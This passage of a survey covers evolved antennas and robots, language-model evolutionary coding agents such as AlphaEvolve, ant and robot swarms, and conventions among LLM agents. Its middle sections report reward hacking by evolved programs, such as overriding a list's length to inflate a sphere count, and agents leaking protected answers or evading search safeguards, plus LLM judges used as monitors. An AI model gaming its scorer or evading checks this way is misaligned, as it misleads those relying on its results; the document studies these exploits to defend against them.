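Each satellite carried two antennas, so the team also compared pairs on a mock-up of the spacecraft. Two conventionally designed antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each kind achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) more cautiously describe the evolved and conventional designs as comparable in performance. They report that three copies of the evolved antenna flew successfully between 22 March and 30 June 2006.

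The antenna was easier to transfer than Thompson's circuit because its performance depends mainly on the shape of a wire, which a workshop can reproduce. The chamber tests also did not rely on the simulator that had guided the search, so a simulator error could not have produced a false pass.

### Recent transfers to hardware

Robots that run outdoors are harder to simulate than antennas. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, built robots from modules, each made of two rigid links and a motor. Five modules can fit together in about 100 billion ways. A program searched these designs in simulation and trained a controller for each one it tried. During training it randomly varied the robot's weight, friction and other properties, and the delay in the wireless link to the controlling computer. This is similar to Thompson's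 plan to use several chips, but with simulated differences instead of real ones.

Yu and colleagues built three of the designs the program found. Although the controllers had trained only on a flat surface, the robots walked over grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots without further tuning. The three-module robot sometimes flipped over on leaf litter but could right itself. A single module could roll across concrete and uneven bricks but not grass. The results are encouraging, but three selected designs are not enough to establish how often a design from this search would transfer.

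The 2025 search used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new design by estimating from earlier results where good ones are likely to be, although Yu and colleagues call the process evolution. Northwestern University's 2026 news release about the robots, *evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die*, instead describes an algorithm that bred new designs by combining and mutating earlier ones.

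*RoboBridge* (2026) reports that task skills developed in simulation gave real robots a useful start, and that ten episodes of physical practice improved those skills further. The "evolved" skills came from an AI agent that learns from its own attempts, so this is not direct evidence about genetic algorithms.

Evolved software can also be tested on new inputs. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) evolved programs that arrange circuits on FPGAs, tuning each on one circuit and then running it unchanged on others. Of the 19 transfers that finished, 17 gave better results than the standard program. Some programs did at least as well on a new circuit as on their original one, while others gained most on the original.

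## Evolutionary search with language models

Most of the searches described so far varied their candidates at random. An evolutionary coding agent is an evolutionary search over programs in which a language model, already trained on large amounts of text and code, writes the variations. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025.

### How the loop works

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list three things that a user of AlphaEvolve supplies: a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that scores every candidate. The system cannot modify the evaluation function. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

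1. It picks some of the better-scoring programs from its store.
2. It puts their code and the problem description into a prompt, and a language model writes a changed version.
3. It runs the new program, and the evaluation function scores the result.
4. It adds the program to the store if it runs correctly and scores well.

The store is often divided into several populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange their best programs. The separation stops one early success from taking over every island at once. AlphaEvolve can also use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features that can keep the store varied.

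Evolution can produce a program that then searches for the answer. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used this approach in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* to find mathematical objects. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and was scored on the quality of what it found. One slow call to the language model could start a fast search through millions of objects. In a harder mode, the program had to produce a solution for any problem size, and the evaluator averaged its results over many sizes.

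AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples. Several open-source systems now use the same loop, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

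### What changes when the variations are informed

A random change to one character of a program usually breaks it, whereas a language model mostly writes code that runs and can replace a whole method in a single edit. For example, if a program packs circles by moving them at random, the model can swap in a standard optimisation routine. Each variation takes far more computation to produce than a random one, so the search tries fewer of them.

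Unlike a search that flips bits at random, a search that uses a language model can also make use of hints. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a q-by-q grid with a particular property involving lines. Its first attempts left out roughly q log q of the q² points. The researchers then reran the experiment, mentioning that a set could leave out about q<sup>3/2</sup> points but not explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full amount. For q = 961, ignoring constant factors, the number of points left out rises from about 6,600 to about 29,800.

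Language models also change which exploits an evolutionary search can find. Random mutation may never find a flaw that raises the score only when many details are right at once, but a language model can write all of those details in one edit.

### Exploits that the evaluator allowed

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments. Some problems required a function that never falls below zero, and a verifier that checks this only at selected points will miss a dip between them. Terence Tao, who worked on the project, gives another case in a blog post listed on neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a polygon in which every vertex is equally far from four others. The first verifier accepted approximately equal distances, so four vertices in almost the same place would pass because their distances from any other point are nearly equal.

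Bäuerle and colleagues studied how people outside the development team dealt with such exploits. They gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians, all faculty members or senior researchers, who ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems over three months. Exploits were frequent, although the study does not report how many there were.

One participant described a program that created a new type of list and redefined how its length was calculated, which Python allows. If an evaluation function awards one point for each sphere in a packing and uses the list's length as the count, a list of ten spheres whose length is set to one million scores one million. The program gets this score without altering the evaluation function, because the function relies on an object that the program built. An evaluator that copies the spheres into an ordinary list and counts the copy would avoid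 this problem.

The mathematicians had two safeguards before a full run, which could take days. A critique agent, which was a language model with a list of exploits the AlphaEvolve team had already met, checked the experiment's setup for similar weaknesses. A trial run in an isolated environment also showed the user the scores and a picture of the result.

The critique agent caught many common exploits, and the trial run exposed missing constraints and plain mistakes. But new exploits still often emerged during the full runs, because the trial run takes place before thousands of rounds of selection have searched the setup for weaknesses, and a list of known exploits leaves out new ones. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Bäuerle and colleagues do not report how many exploits each safeguard caught or missed, and they acknowledge that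 they have limited evidence that their tools are effective.

Participants judged progress mainly from the score chart, the mathematical objects and the pictures, because the programs could exceed 1,000 lines. They then changed the setup and started again. Closing a loophole could conflict with guiding the search. One experiment aimed to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search no guidance, so the participant considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that a 99% solution is very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search explore partial solutions while still favouring complete ones.

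An exploit can also displace a genuine solution during the search. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is short. Two evolved programs kept everything, and the evaluator did not check how much they kept. In another case, a genuine program led the search at step 1,073, but by step 1,264 an exploit had the top score and the search had discarded the genuine program. The researchers reported the earlier program as their result.

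Preventing an agent from altering its scorer is still worthwhile, but the agent can cheat in other ways. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models improve the software that surrounds another model. The evolving agent can read its validation scores but cannot write to the scorers. The researchers also had to guard against agents that passed protected answers to the software under test, looked up answers on the web, or evaded the safeguard against such searches.

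### A second agent as judge

Because nobody can list every exploit in advance, some systems use a language model to inspect each candidate. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains a model to write machine-learning programs and uses a language model as a judge to inspect each program before it runs. One program shuffled the sample answers and submitted them as its own. If the judge detects an exploit, the program does not run and the model being trained receives a penalty.

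*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a coding agent reads a parent program, improves it and tests the changes. After the evaluator scores the result, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper does not allow programs flagged as exploits to become parents.

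Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on one task, which was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles cannot overlap, so their total area is at most 1, which limits the sum of the radii to

√(26 / π) ≈ 2.88

The best human result was 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358. Without the judge, the stronger of Vesper's two models produced programs that scored more than ten billion.

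| Model that wrote the programs | Could consult past trials | Programs per run | Flagged per run | Best score with judge | Best score without judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 26 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 92 | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

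The counts are averages over two runs, and the last column leaves out scores above 3. (For the first row, Ishibashi and colleagues also give a slightly different count, 29 flagged out of 352.) The table shows that exploits can be common, but not that barring them from reproduction leads to a better design. In every row, the best score without the judge equals or exceeds the best score with it. The judge uses part of the computing budget, which may explain some of the difference, and two runs are too few to establish whether it helps. Exploits are also unusually easy to catch in circle packing, because a simple limit rules out the most extreme scores. A judge may be more useful on problems without such a limit.

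Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. This is plausible, but it is based on two models and one task. The judge was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so it may have missed exploits that the same model wrote. But the weaker model's scores stayed within the possible range even without a judge, which suggests it produced no gross exploits.

Nobody measured the judge's error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 1,000 programs are exploits, and that the judge flags 90% of the exploits and 5% of the legitimate programs. It misses 8 exploits and wrongly bars 46 legitimate programs, more than a third of the 118 it flags. One missed exploit with an enormous score can still dominate the choice of parents. The wrongly barred programs may include the most original ones, since unusual solutions can look like mistakes. Hodjat's team, for example, suspected a bug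 when a correct multiplexer program seemed to have too few rules.

A judge that helps decide which programs reproduce is part of the fitness function, so selection can also favour programs that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Dharna and colleagues note that language models can make themselves appear more successful by manipulating the systems that label their work.

### Discoveries with a checked result

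Judging a result is easier when it is a mathematical object, because a checker can test the object and ignore how the program found it. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine of their crossings. A computer can check all 219,450 such combinations of rows and columns in a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns.

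The search found a valid grid of this size with 116 ones. Mathematicians had already proved that no grid of this size can have more, so 116 is the maximum. Bhan and colleagues settled two other grid sizes in the same way and found lower limits for 41 more, for less than $30 per size. Those 41 limits are valid, but the true maximums may be higher. The search found the right number for only four of seven sizes whose answers were already known.

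Georgiev and colleagues obtained a result that covers infinitely many cases. They took a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines wrap around at the edges. A Kakeya set in this grid contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

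p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. Testing the program on many primes could not prove the formula for all of them. A second AI system, Deep Think, therefore wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The improvement itself is small, because the previous best formula had the same first two terms.

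Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two. A search that finds no improvement can also be informative. In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026), Tao describes using such tools to test possible inequalities for counterexamples before looking for a proof.

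Outside mathematics, a competition can provide an independent check. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved strategies for a maritime game of capture the flag with three players on each side. The search started from four handwritten programs and produced tactics that none of them contained, such as looking several moves ahead. One evolved strategy came first in the physical hardware part of a 2026 competition and third in the simulated part.

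The score that guided this search was unreliable because each candidate played only three games against each opponent. In early tests, these scores barely correlated with results over 20 to 40 games (rank correlation 0.11). Li and colleagues therefore retested promising candidates over 20 games per opponent and added each new champion to the set of opponents. Their strategies won 62% of games against unfamiliar opponents. Strategies from ShinkaEvolve, using the same language model, won 78% against familiar opponents but only 34% against unfamiliar ones.

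### Whether a high score means a new idea

A checked result can be correct without containing a new idea. AlphaEvolve's Kakeya construction in four dimensions was close to one already published. Georgiev and colleagues had not given it that paper, but the work may have been in the language model's training data. Looking ahead in a game is also an old technique, even if the handwritten strategies had not used it.

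Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, looked for new ideas in the histories of 121 runs. Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers four frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks (six mathematical and ten from programming contests). About 30% of the lines of code that a typical run added were identical to ones deleted earlier in the same lineage, often only about five steps before. Restoring a deleted line can be a sensible way to undo a bad edit, but it doesn't introduce a new idea. The share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

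The most common edits changed numerical settings without changing the method. To see how much this tuning could achieve, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numbers, using Bayesian optimisation with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the full run's best score. In one case, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886.

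Edits that changed a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. Edits that brought in outside software seemed the most useful, but this finding is uncertain because a language model labelled the edits, and outside software was the one category where its labels did not agree well with a human checker's.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether gains carried over to new data by rescoring the contest programs on the organisers' private tests. They found that two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, improving on the public tests without a matching gain on the private ones.

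A more basic test removes evolution. The experimenter asks the language model for many independent programs, never shows it an earlier attempt, and keeps the best. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that earlier comparisons of this kind were unfair because they gave both methods the same number of programs. An evolved program uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because its prompt includes existing code that grows during the run. In their measurements, an evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent one used between 4,000 and 6,000.

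With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 combinations of task and method, and did slightly worse in one. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good program keeps improving the results on this problem, whereas on the others a fresh attempt is almost as good.

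A larger budget would probably favour evolution, which was still improving when the run ended, while sampling had almost stopped improving. The result also depends on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-5 mini, evolution won by 53% to 59% on a task where the two methods had been nearly level.

One apparent triumph for evolution was an exploit. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), by Oved, Pony and colleagues, programs had to schedule three batches of 100 database transactions, and the score was

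1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

The evaluator checked that a schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that it included every transaction. The winning program scheduled one transaction from each batch, finished in 46 units of time and scored 21,277. The best program that scheduled all 300 transactions scored 4,386. The second-placed program left out about 45. When Oved and colleagues later credited only complete schedules, the winning method's advantage over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5 to 2%.

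Only two of the winning method's 40 runs produced the extreme version of this exploit. A researcher who ran the method once or twice, as is common, would probably have missed it. Running a search many times and keeping the best result makes exploits more likely to appear, and it can change which method looks best. On a task about planning data transfers, a method called EvoX came last of three when each ran once, but first when each ran 40 times and kept its best result.

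Evolution most clearly outperforms sampling with GPT-5 mini on the Heilbronn problem. But Pelleriti and colleagues raised a score on a version of this problem from 0.521 to 0.886 by adjusting numbers alone. Evolution may therefore do better there partly because it can keep tuning a good program, while each independent attempt has to start again.

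## Swarms: unplanned group behaviour from local rules

An evolutionary search builds on earlier successes that a fitness function selected. Ants also build on what earlier ants did, but nothing scores the result. Each ant tends to follow the chemical trail others have left and adds to it, whether the trail is a short cut or a detour. The colony's behaviour can therefore depend on early accidents, crowding and breaks in the group, none of which appears in the rule for a single ant.

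### How trails lock in a choice

In an experiment published in 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues gave a colony of Argentine ants a bridge with two branches to the same food. The ants used both branches about equally at first, but eventually settled on one. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants*, give the formula that Deneubourg used for such choices. The chance that the next ant takes branch A is

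(k + A)<sup>n</sup> / ((k + A)<sup>n</sup> + (k + B)<sup>n</sup>)

Here A and B are the amounts of trail on the two branches, counted below as the number of ants that have passed. The constant k sets how much trail the ants need before they respond strongly, and n sets how disproportionately they favour the stronger trail. An n of about 2 fits the bridge experiment. With n = 2 and k = 20, the formula gives:

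| Ants so far on A | Ants so far on B | A's share so far | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 69% |
| 40 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 400 | 100 | 80% | 92% |

When the first ten ants have all taken A, the next ant's chance of taking A is well below A's share of the crossings so far, so that share will probably fall. At 40 to 10, the chance equals the share. At 400 to 100, the chance is higher than the share, and A's lead will probably keep growing. The colony can easily change its choice while only a few dozen ants have crossed, but hardly at all after several hundred. If n were 1, neither branch would win, and the colony would drift to some fixed split, typically within about eight percentage points of even.

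Ants following the same rule can find the shorter of two paths without any ant comparing their lengths. Trail builds up faster where trips take less time, as IRIDIA's *Behavior of real ants* explains. Suppose ants have made 40 passages on a short branch and 20 on one twice as long. The next ant then has a 69% chance of taking the short branch, which widens the gap further.

But the rule can keep a colony on a poor path. If the short branch opens only after 400 ants have used the long one, then under the formula the next ant has about a 1 in 440 chance of trying it. Evaporation weakens the old trail, but the ants walking on it keep renewing it. Whether the colony finds the short path can therefore depend on whether it was open at the start.

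It is tempting to read Deneubourg's formula as the rule that each ant follows. Perna and colleagues checked this by filming ants in an open arena and analysing about 600,000 movements. They estimated the trail at each spot from the number of ants that had already passed there. On average, an ant turned toward the stronger side by an angle proportional to

(L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the amounts of trail on its left and right. This is a proportional response, like an n of 1, and by itself it should not make a colony settle on one branch. Yet when Perna and colleagues simulated ants that turned this way on a forked bridge, about 70% ended up on the same branch.

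They attribute the difference to the ants' imprecise walking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step moves an ant an average of 0.1 millimetres toward the stronger side, with a typical random error of 1 millimetre. After one step, the ant is on the stronger side 54% of the time. After 100 steps, the average drift is 10 millimetres. The random errors partly cancel, so their total is also typically 10 millimetres, and the ant is on the stronger side 84% of the time. A weak preference at each step has become a strong one by the time the ant reaches the fork. Researchers had inferred from the colony's choice that each ant responded disproportionately, which was wrong for these ants.

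### Crowding

Reinforcement would eventually put almost every ant on one trail, but a trail has limited room. In *The organization of traffic in ant colonies*, Théraulaz describes ant traffic as a mix of interactions that draw ants together and others that disperse them.

Crowding can spread ants across both branches when the trail alone would keep most of them on one. At 400 ants to 100, the formula gives a 92% chance that a new arrival heads for branch A. If collisions at a crowded entrance divert half of these ants to branch B, 46% of arrivals use A and 54% use B, although no ant has a rule about sharing the traffic. On a bridge with one short and one long branch, the same collisions would send some ants the long way even if the short trail was much stronger. This may still bring in food faster than having them queue for the short branch.

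### Splitting and the ant mill

A flock of boids can part around an obstacle and reunite, but a group that splits does not always recover. Army ants hunt in large columns and follow one another's trails. If a disturbance to the trail cuts some foragers off from the main column, they can end up running in a densely packed circle until they all die of exhaustion, according to a passage quoted by the New Statesman. *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) related this behaviour to the way ants follow trails.

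In a column, following the ants ahead normally keeps an ant with its colony and leads it to food or back to the nest. In a closed circle there is always an ant ahead, so the same rule keeps the ants circling. If they keep laying trail, each lap makes the circle more attractive. Iain Couzin and Nigel Franks reported in 2003 that this circling, called a mill, results from simple rules of motion. After a period of disorder, the ants all settle on the same direction of travel, which is random. Mills can form even when none of the ants is sick or injured.

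Engineers can write a rule that makes separation less likely. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) describes robots that regularly broadcast their own identities and those of their neighbours. When a robot loses contact with another, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with the lost robot. If the count is at or below a threshold, usually two or three, the robot turns round, on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. This keeps the group together, but a broken robot can also hold the others back.

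### A partly failed robot can anchor the swarm

Winfield and Nembrini examined how the possible faults of a single robot would affect a swarm moving toward a beacon. A robot with a failed radio wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle. A failed beacon sensor makes almost no difference, because the swarm's motion depends on many robots. Motor failure is more serious, because the robot stands still but keeps transmitting, so the others treat it as a member of the group and tend not to leave it.

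Bjerknes and Winfield tested this with ten e-puck robots and a related set of rules in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. Each robot avoids close neighbours and turns toward its estimate of the group's centre if it has not avoided anything for 2.5 seconds. A simple sensor detects whether the beacon is visible, and other robots can block the view. Robots that see the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours. This difference moves the group toward the beacon, although no robot can sense the beacon's direction. The method needs at least five robots.

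Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled some robots and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each case.

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot fails completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot loses only its motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

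A robot that has lost only its motors does more harm than a completely dead one, which is just an obstacle. The robot with failed motors still flashes the infrared signal that the others use to find the group, so it attracts them. In the six successful runs with two such robots, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with them. In this swarm, a robot that detected its own motor failure could help the others by switching off its signal.

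Bjerknes and Winfield argue that larger swarms cope worse with robot failures, even though they have more spare robots. The swarm's diameter grows with the square root of the number of robots, N, and its speed falls with the square root of N, so the time it needs to get clear of a failed robot grows in proportion to N, at 87.9 seconds per robot. A larger swarm also has more failures in any given period. The expected number of new failures while the swarm is getting clear therefore grows roughly with the square of N, but the number it can tolerate grows only with N.

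To turn this into a probability, they assume that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a figure from a survey of 13 other robots, and that the swarm copes if at least 90% of its robots keep working. If p is the chance that one robot survives the period, the chance that at least k of N survive is

Σ (N choose i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>N − i</sup>, summed from i = k to i = N

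| Robots | Time to get clear | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Chance that the swarm copes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |

If robots ran for 24 hours between failures, a swarm of about 70 could reach 90%. The exact figures are uncertain, since the 90% rule comes from experiments with ten robots and the model treats every failure as the worst kind. The experiments still refute the general claim that swarms are robust by nature, since one clear exception is enough. Yet in 2026 Jin and colleagues still list robustness and fault tolerance among the benefits of building coherent group behaviour from local rules.

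Experiments that seem to support the claim often test a milder kind of failure. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015), researchers removed robots while the swarm was monitoring an area of water, and the area covered shrank only in proportion to the number removed. But a removed robot cannot attract or obstruct the others, as one that breaks down and stays in the water might.

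Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system, with robots that detect faulty neighbours and respond to them. They warn that partial failures may be very hard to detect. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with potential faults before they hinder the swarm, since many faults develop gradually. This method performed at least as well as waiting for a failure in almost all the cases tested.

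### Mapping what a group of robots can do

Most swarm engineers start from a behaviour they want and look for rules that produce it. Some researchers instead start from a robot and ask what behaviours a group of such robots could produce. An engineer with a list of those behaviours could see some of the unplanned ones before they occur in use.

Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, studied simulated two-wheeled robots with no memory and one sensor, which detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. The controller consists of four numbers, the two wheel speeds when the sensor detects a robot and the two when it does not. Groups of 24 such robots can gather, disperse, follow the walls, chase one another in an evenly spaced circle, or mill around a central point.

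Mattson and Brown searched for such behaviours with novelty search, which needs a way to measure how different two behaviours are. Earlier researchers had chosen five measures by hand, such as average speed and how scattered the group is. Mattson and Brown trained a neural network to make the comparison:

1. They simulated 10,000 random controllers and turned the last part of each run into a small picture of the robots' paths.
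2. They trained the network to place each picture close to a rotated and cropped copy of itself, and further from a picture of a different run.
3. A person sorted some of the pictures into classes, and further training moved pictures of the same class closer together.
4. Novelty search used the network's distances to look for new behaviours, and a clustering program picked 12 or 16 representative ones.

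They also filtered out controllers that seemed unlikely to produce anything interesting, such as those that barely moved or ignored other robots. The table gives the average number of different classes among the representatives, including a catch-all class for random movement.

| Method | Robots with one sensor | Robots with two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Random controllers | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Random controllers, filtered | 4.9 | 4.8 |
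| Novelty search, hand-chosen measures | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Novelty search, trained network | 6.0 | 6.1 |

With one sensor, a simple filter accounts for much of the improvement over random choice, and the trained network adds little to the hand-chosen measures. The network helps more with two sensors, for which nobody had worked out suitable measures. However, it missed a rare behaviour in which the robots follow one another along a path with inward curves, which random sampling found once in 160 attempts. A map of this kind can show that a behaviour is possible, but behaviours missing from it may be possible too.

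Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, extended the search to groups in which some robots run one controller and the rest run another. Even with speeds limited to steps of a tenth, this allows about 189 billion combinations. They found 23 behaviours, 18 of them new for robots this simple. In one, a line of robots chases the others like a snake. In another, some robots move outward while the rest fence them in.

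Automatic search did less well here. Novelty search often pursued movements that measured differently but looked like meaningless wandering to a person, and random sampling sometimes beat it. Mattson and colleagues therefore showed a person the three newest-looking behaviours after each of 50 generations and let the person keep the interesting ones. This method found 16.7 behaviours on average, which was 91.4% more than the best automatic search, 38.8% more than a person found among 150 random samples, and 28.15% more than Swarm Chemistry, where a person chooses the parents of each generation.

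The 91.4% overstates the benefit of combining a person with novelty search, because the person in the new method looked at 150 behaviours, while automatic search supplied only 20 for labelling. The comparison with 150 random samples is fairer and shows a gain of 38.8%. The researchers themselves were the human judges, over three trials, and another person might distinguish between behaviours differently.

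### Rewarding robots for accurate predictions

Novelty search rewards a group for behaving differently from earlier groups. Another method, "minimise surprise", rewards each robot for predicting its own next sensor readings. In *The Predicting Swarm* (Kaiser, 2022), each robot has two small neural networks, one to choose its actions and one to make the predictions. The fitness function scores only the predictions. "Surprise" here means the difference between predicted and actual readings, not the engineer's surprise at the behaviour.

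The network that chooses actions still evolves, because it survives or disappears together with its partner. Actions that make the sensor readings easier to predict therefore spread. For example, robots can evolve to form lines without being rewarded for it, because a robot in a stable line always has a neighbour in front and another behind, so its readings hardly change.

Kaiser, who built on earlier work with minimise surprise, gives the loopholes in ordinary scores as one reason for using it. For example, a robot that scores a point for every moment without a collision will probably evolve to stand still. Minimise surprise does not score robots on a task, so they have no task score to exploit, but for the same reason it cannot guarantee useful behaviour. An experimenter can steer the robots' behaviour by fixing some of their predictions in advance. If every robot must predict one neighbour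 in front of it and another behind it, selection favours actions that make those predictions true.

In simulation, the method outperformed random search and produced behaviours about as varied as those from novelty search and MAP-Elites. Kaiser also ran it on real wheeled robots, where the controllers evolved on board during operation. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) reports that adding sensor errors to the simulation led evolution to select group behaviours that tolerated them. This is encouraging, but predictable and robust behaviour can still be useless to the robots' owner.

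### AutoMoDe and the reversal between simulation and reality

When the engineer has a task, AutoMoDe can assemble a state machine for every robot from its ready-made modules. Its search also chooses settings such as the probability of switching from one behaviour to another.

To gather robots on one of two marked areas, such a machine might make each robot explore until it reaches a marked area, stop there, and later leave with a probability that depends on how many neighbours it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this probability is 0.10 per second with two neighbours and 0.01 with eight. A robot then stays for an average of about 10 seconds in a small group and 100 seconds in a large one. The small group loses members, and some of them join the large group, whose members become even less likely to leave. As with the ants' trails, an early lead tends to grow, although no module contains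 an instruction to agree on one area.

This group behaviour can depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. If the real sensors miss most of a robot's neighbours, it may detect two when there are eight, and both groups will keep dissolving. Francesca and colleagues found that evolved neural networks could outscore AutoMoDe's state machines in simulation but score lower than them on real e-pucks. This fits Francesca's argument that flexible networks adapt to the simulator as well as to the task.

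Hunt (2026) points out in *Temperament Engineering* that real robots with the same program also behave differently because they differ in battery charge, motor wear and sensor drift. Hunt argues that a swarm whose members all follow the same strategy may fail when conditions change, and proposes choosing the variation deliberately, for example with a cautious majority and a few bold robots, instead of treating it as a defect, as engineers usually do. The proposal does not include an experiment showing that such swarms do better.

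### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can also settle on a choice that nobody gave them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a naming game with populations of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five games, but its instructions did not mention a wider population.

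With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use one letter, and with three of them this happened within 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The mechanism resembles the ants' trails, with agents' memories in place of the chemical. A letter that has recently produced matches is more likely to be chosen again, which gives other agents more experience of it.

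Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no clear preference at the start. When the only options were Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 made M their first choice in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. A preference appeared by the third game. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, but an agent with the reverse history (Q against M, then M against Q) chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, the average chance of choosing M was 56.3%, and later games amplified this lead.

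Ashery and colleagues conclude that a collective bias can arise from agents that are individually unbiased. The agents are unbiased when their memory is empty, but in the paper's figures each agent already responds unequally to certain histories. A tester could find the bias in a single agent by supplying those histories, but few would think of them before seeing what the group did. Ashery and colleagues argue that developers should test groups of models as well as single ones.

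They also tested how many agents it took to overturn an established convention by always using the other letter. The number varied greatly with the model and the letter. It could take 67% of the population with Llama 2, while in one case with Llama 3 about 2% was enough, or one agent in a population of 48. Populations based on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned the weaker letter even when no agent was set to always use the other one.

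These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the agents met at random and could gain or lose only points for matching letters. The exact thresholds may not apply to newer models or to agents that do real work. But a single agent that never changed its letter converted a whole population while every other agent was following its own instructions.

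## What makes a surprise pleasant or harmful

A result is surprising if it differs from what somebody expected, and harmful if it damages something that somebody values. Both surprising and expected results can be harmful or harmless. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, classify the behaviour of large networks of computers and machines by whether it is expected and whether it is harmful. The same classification works for evolved programs.

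| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
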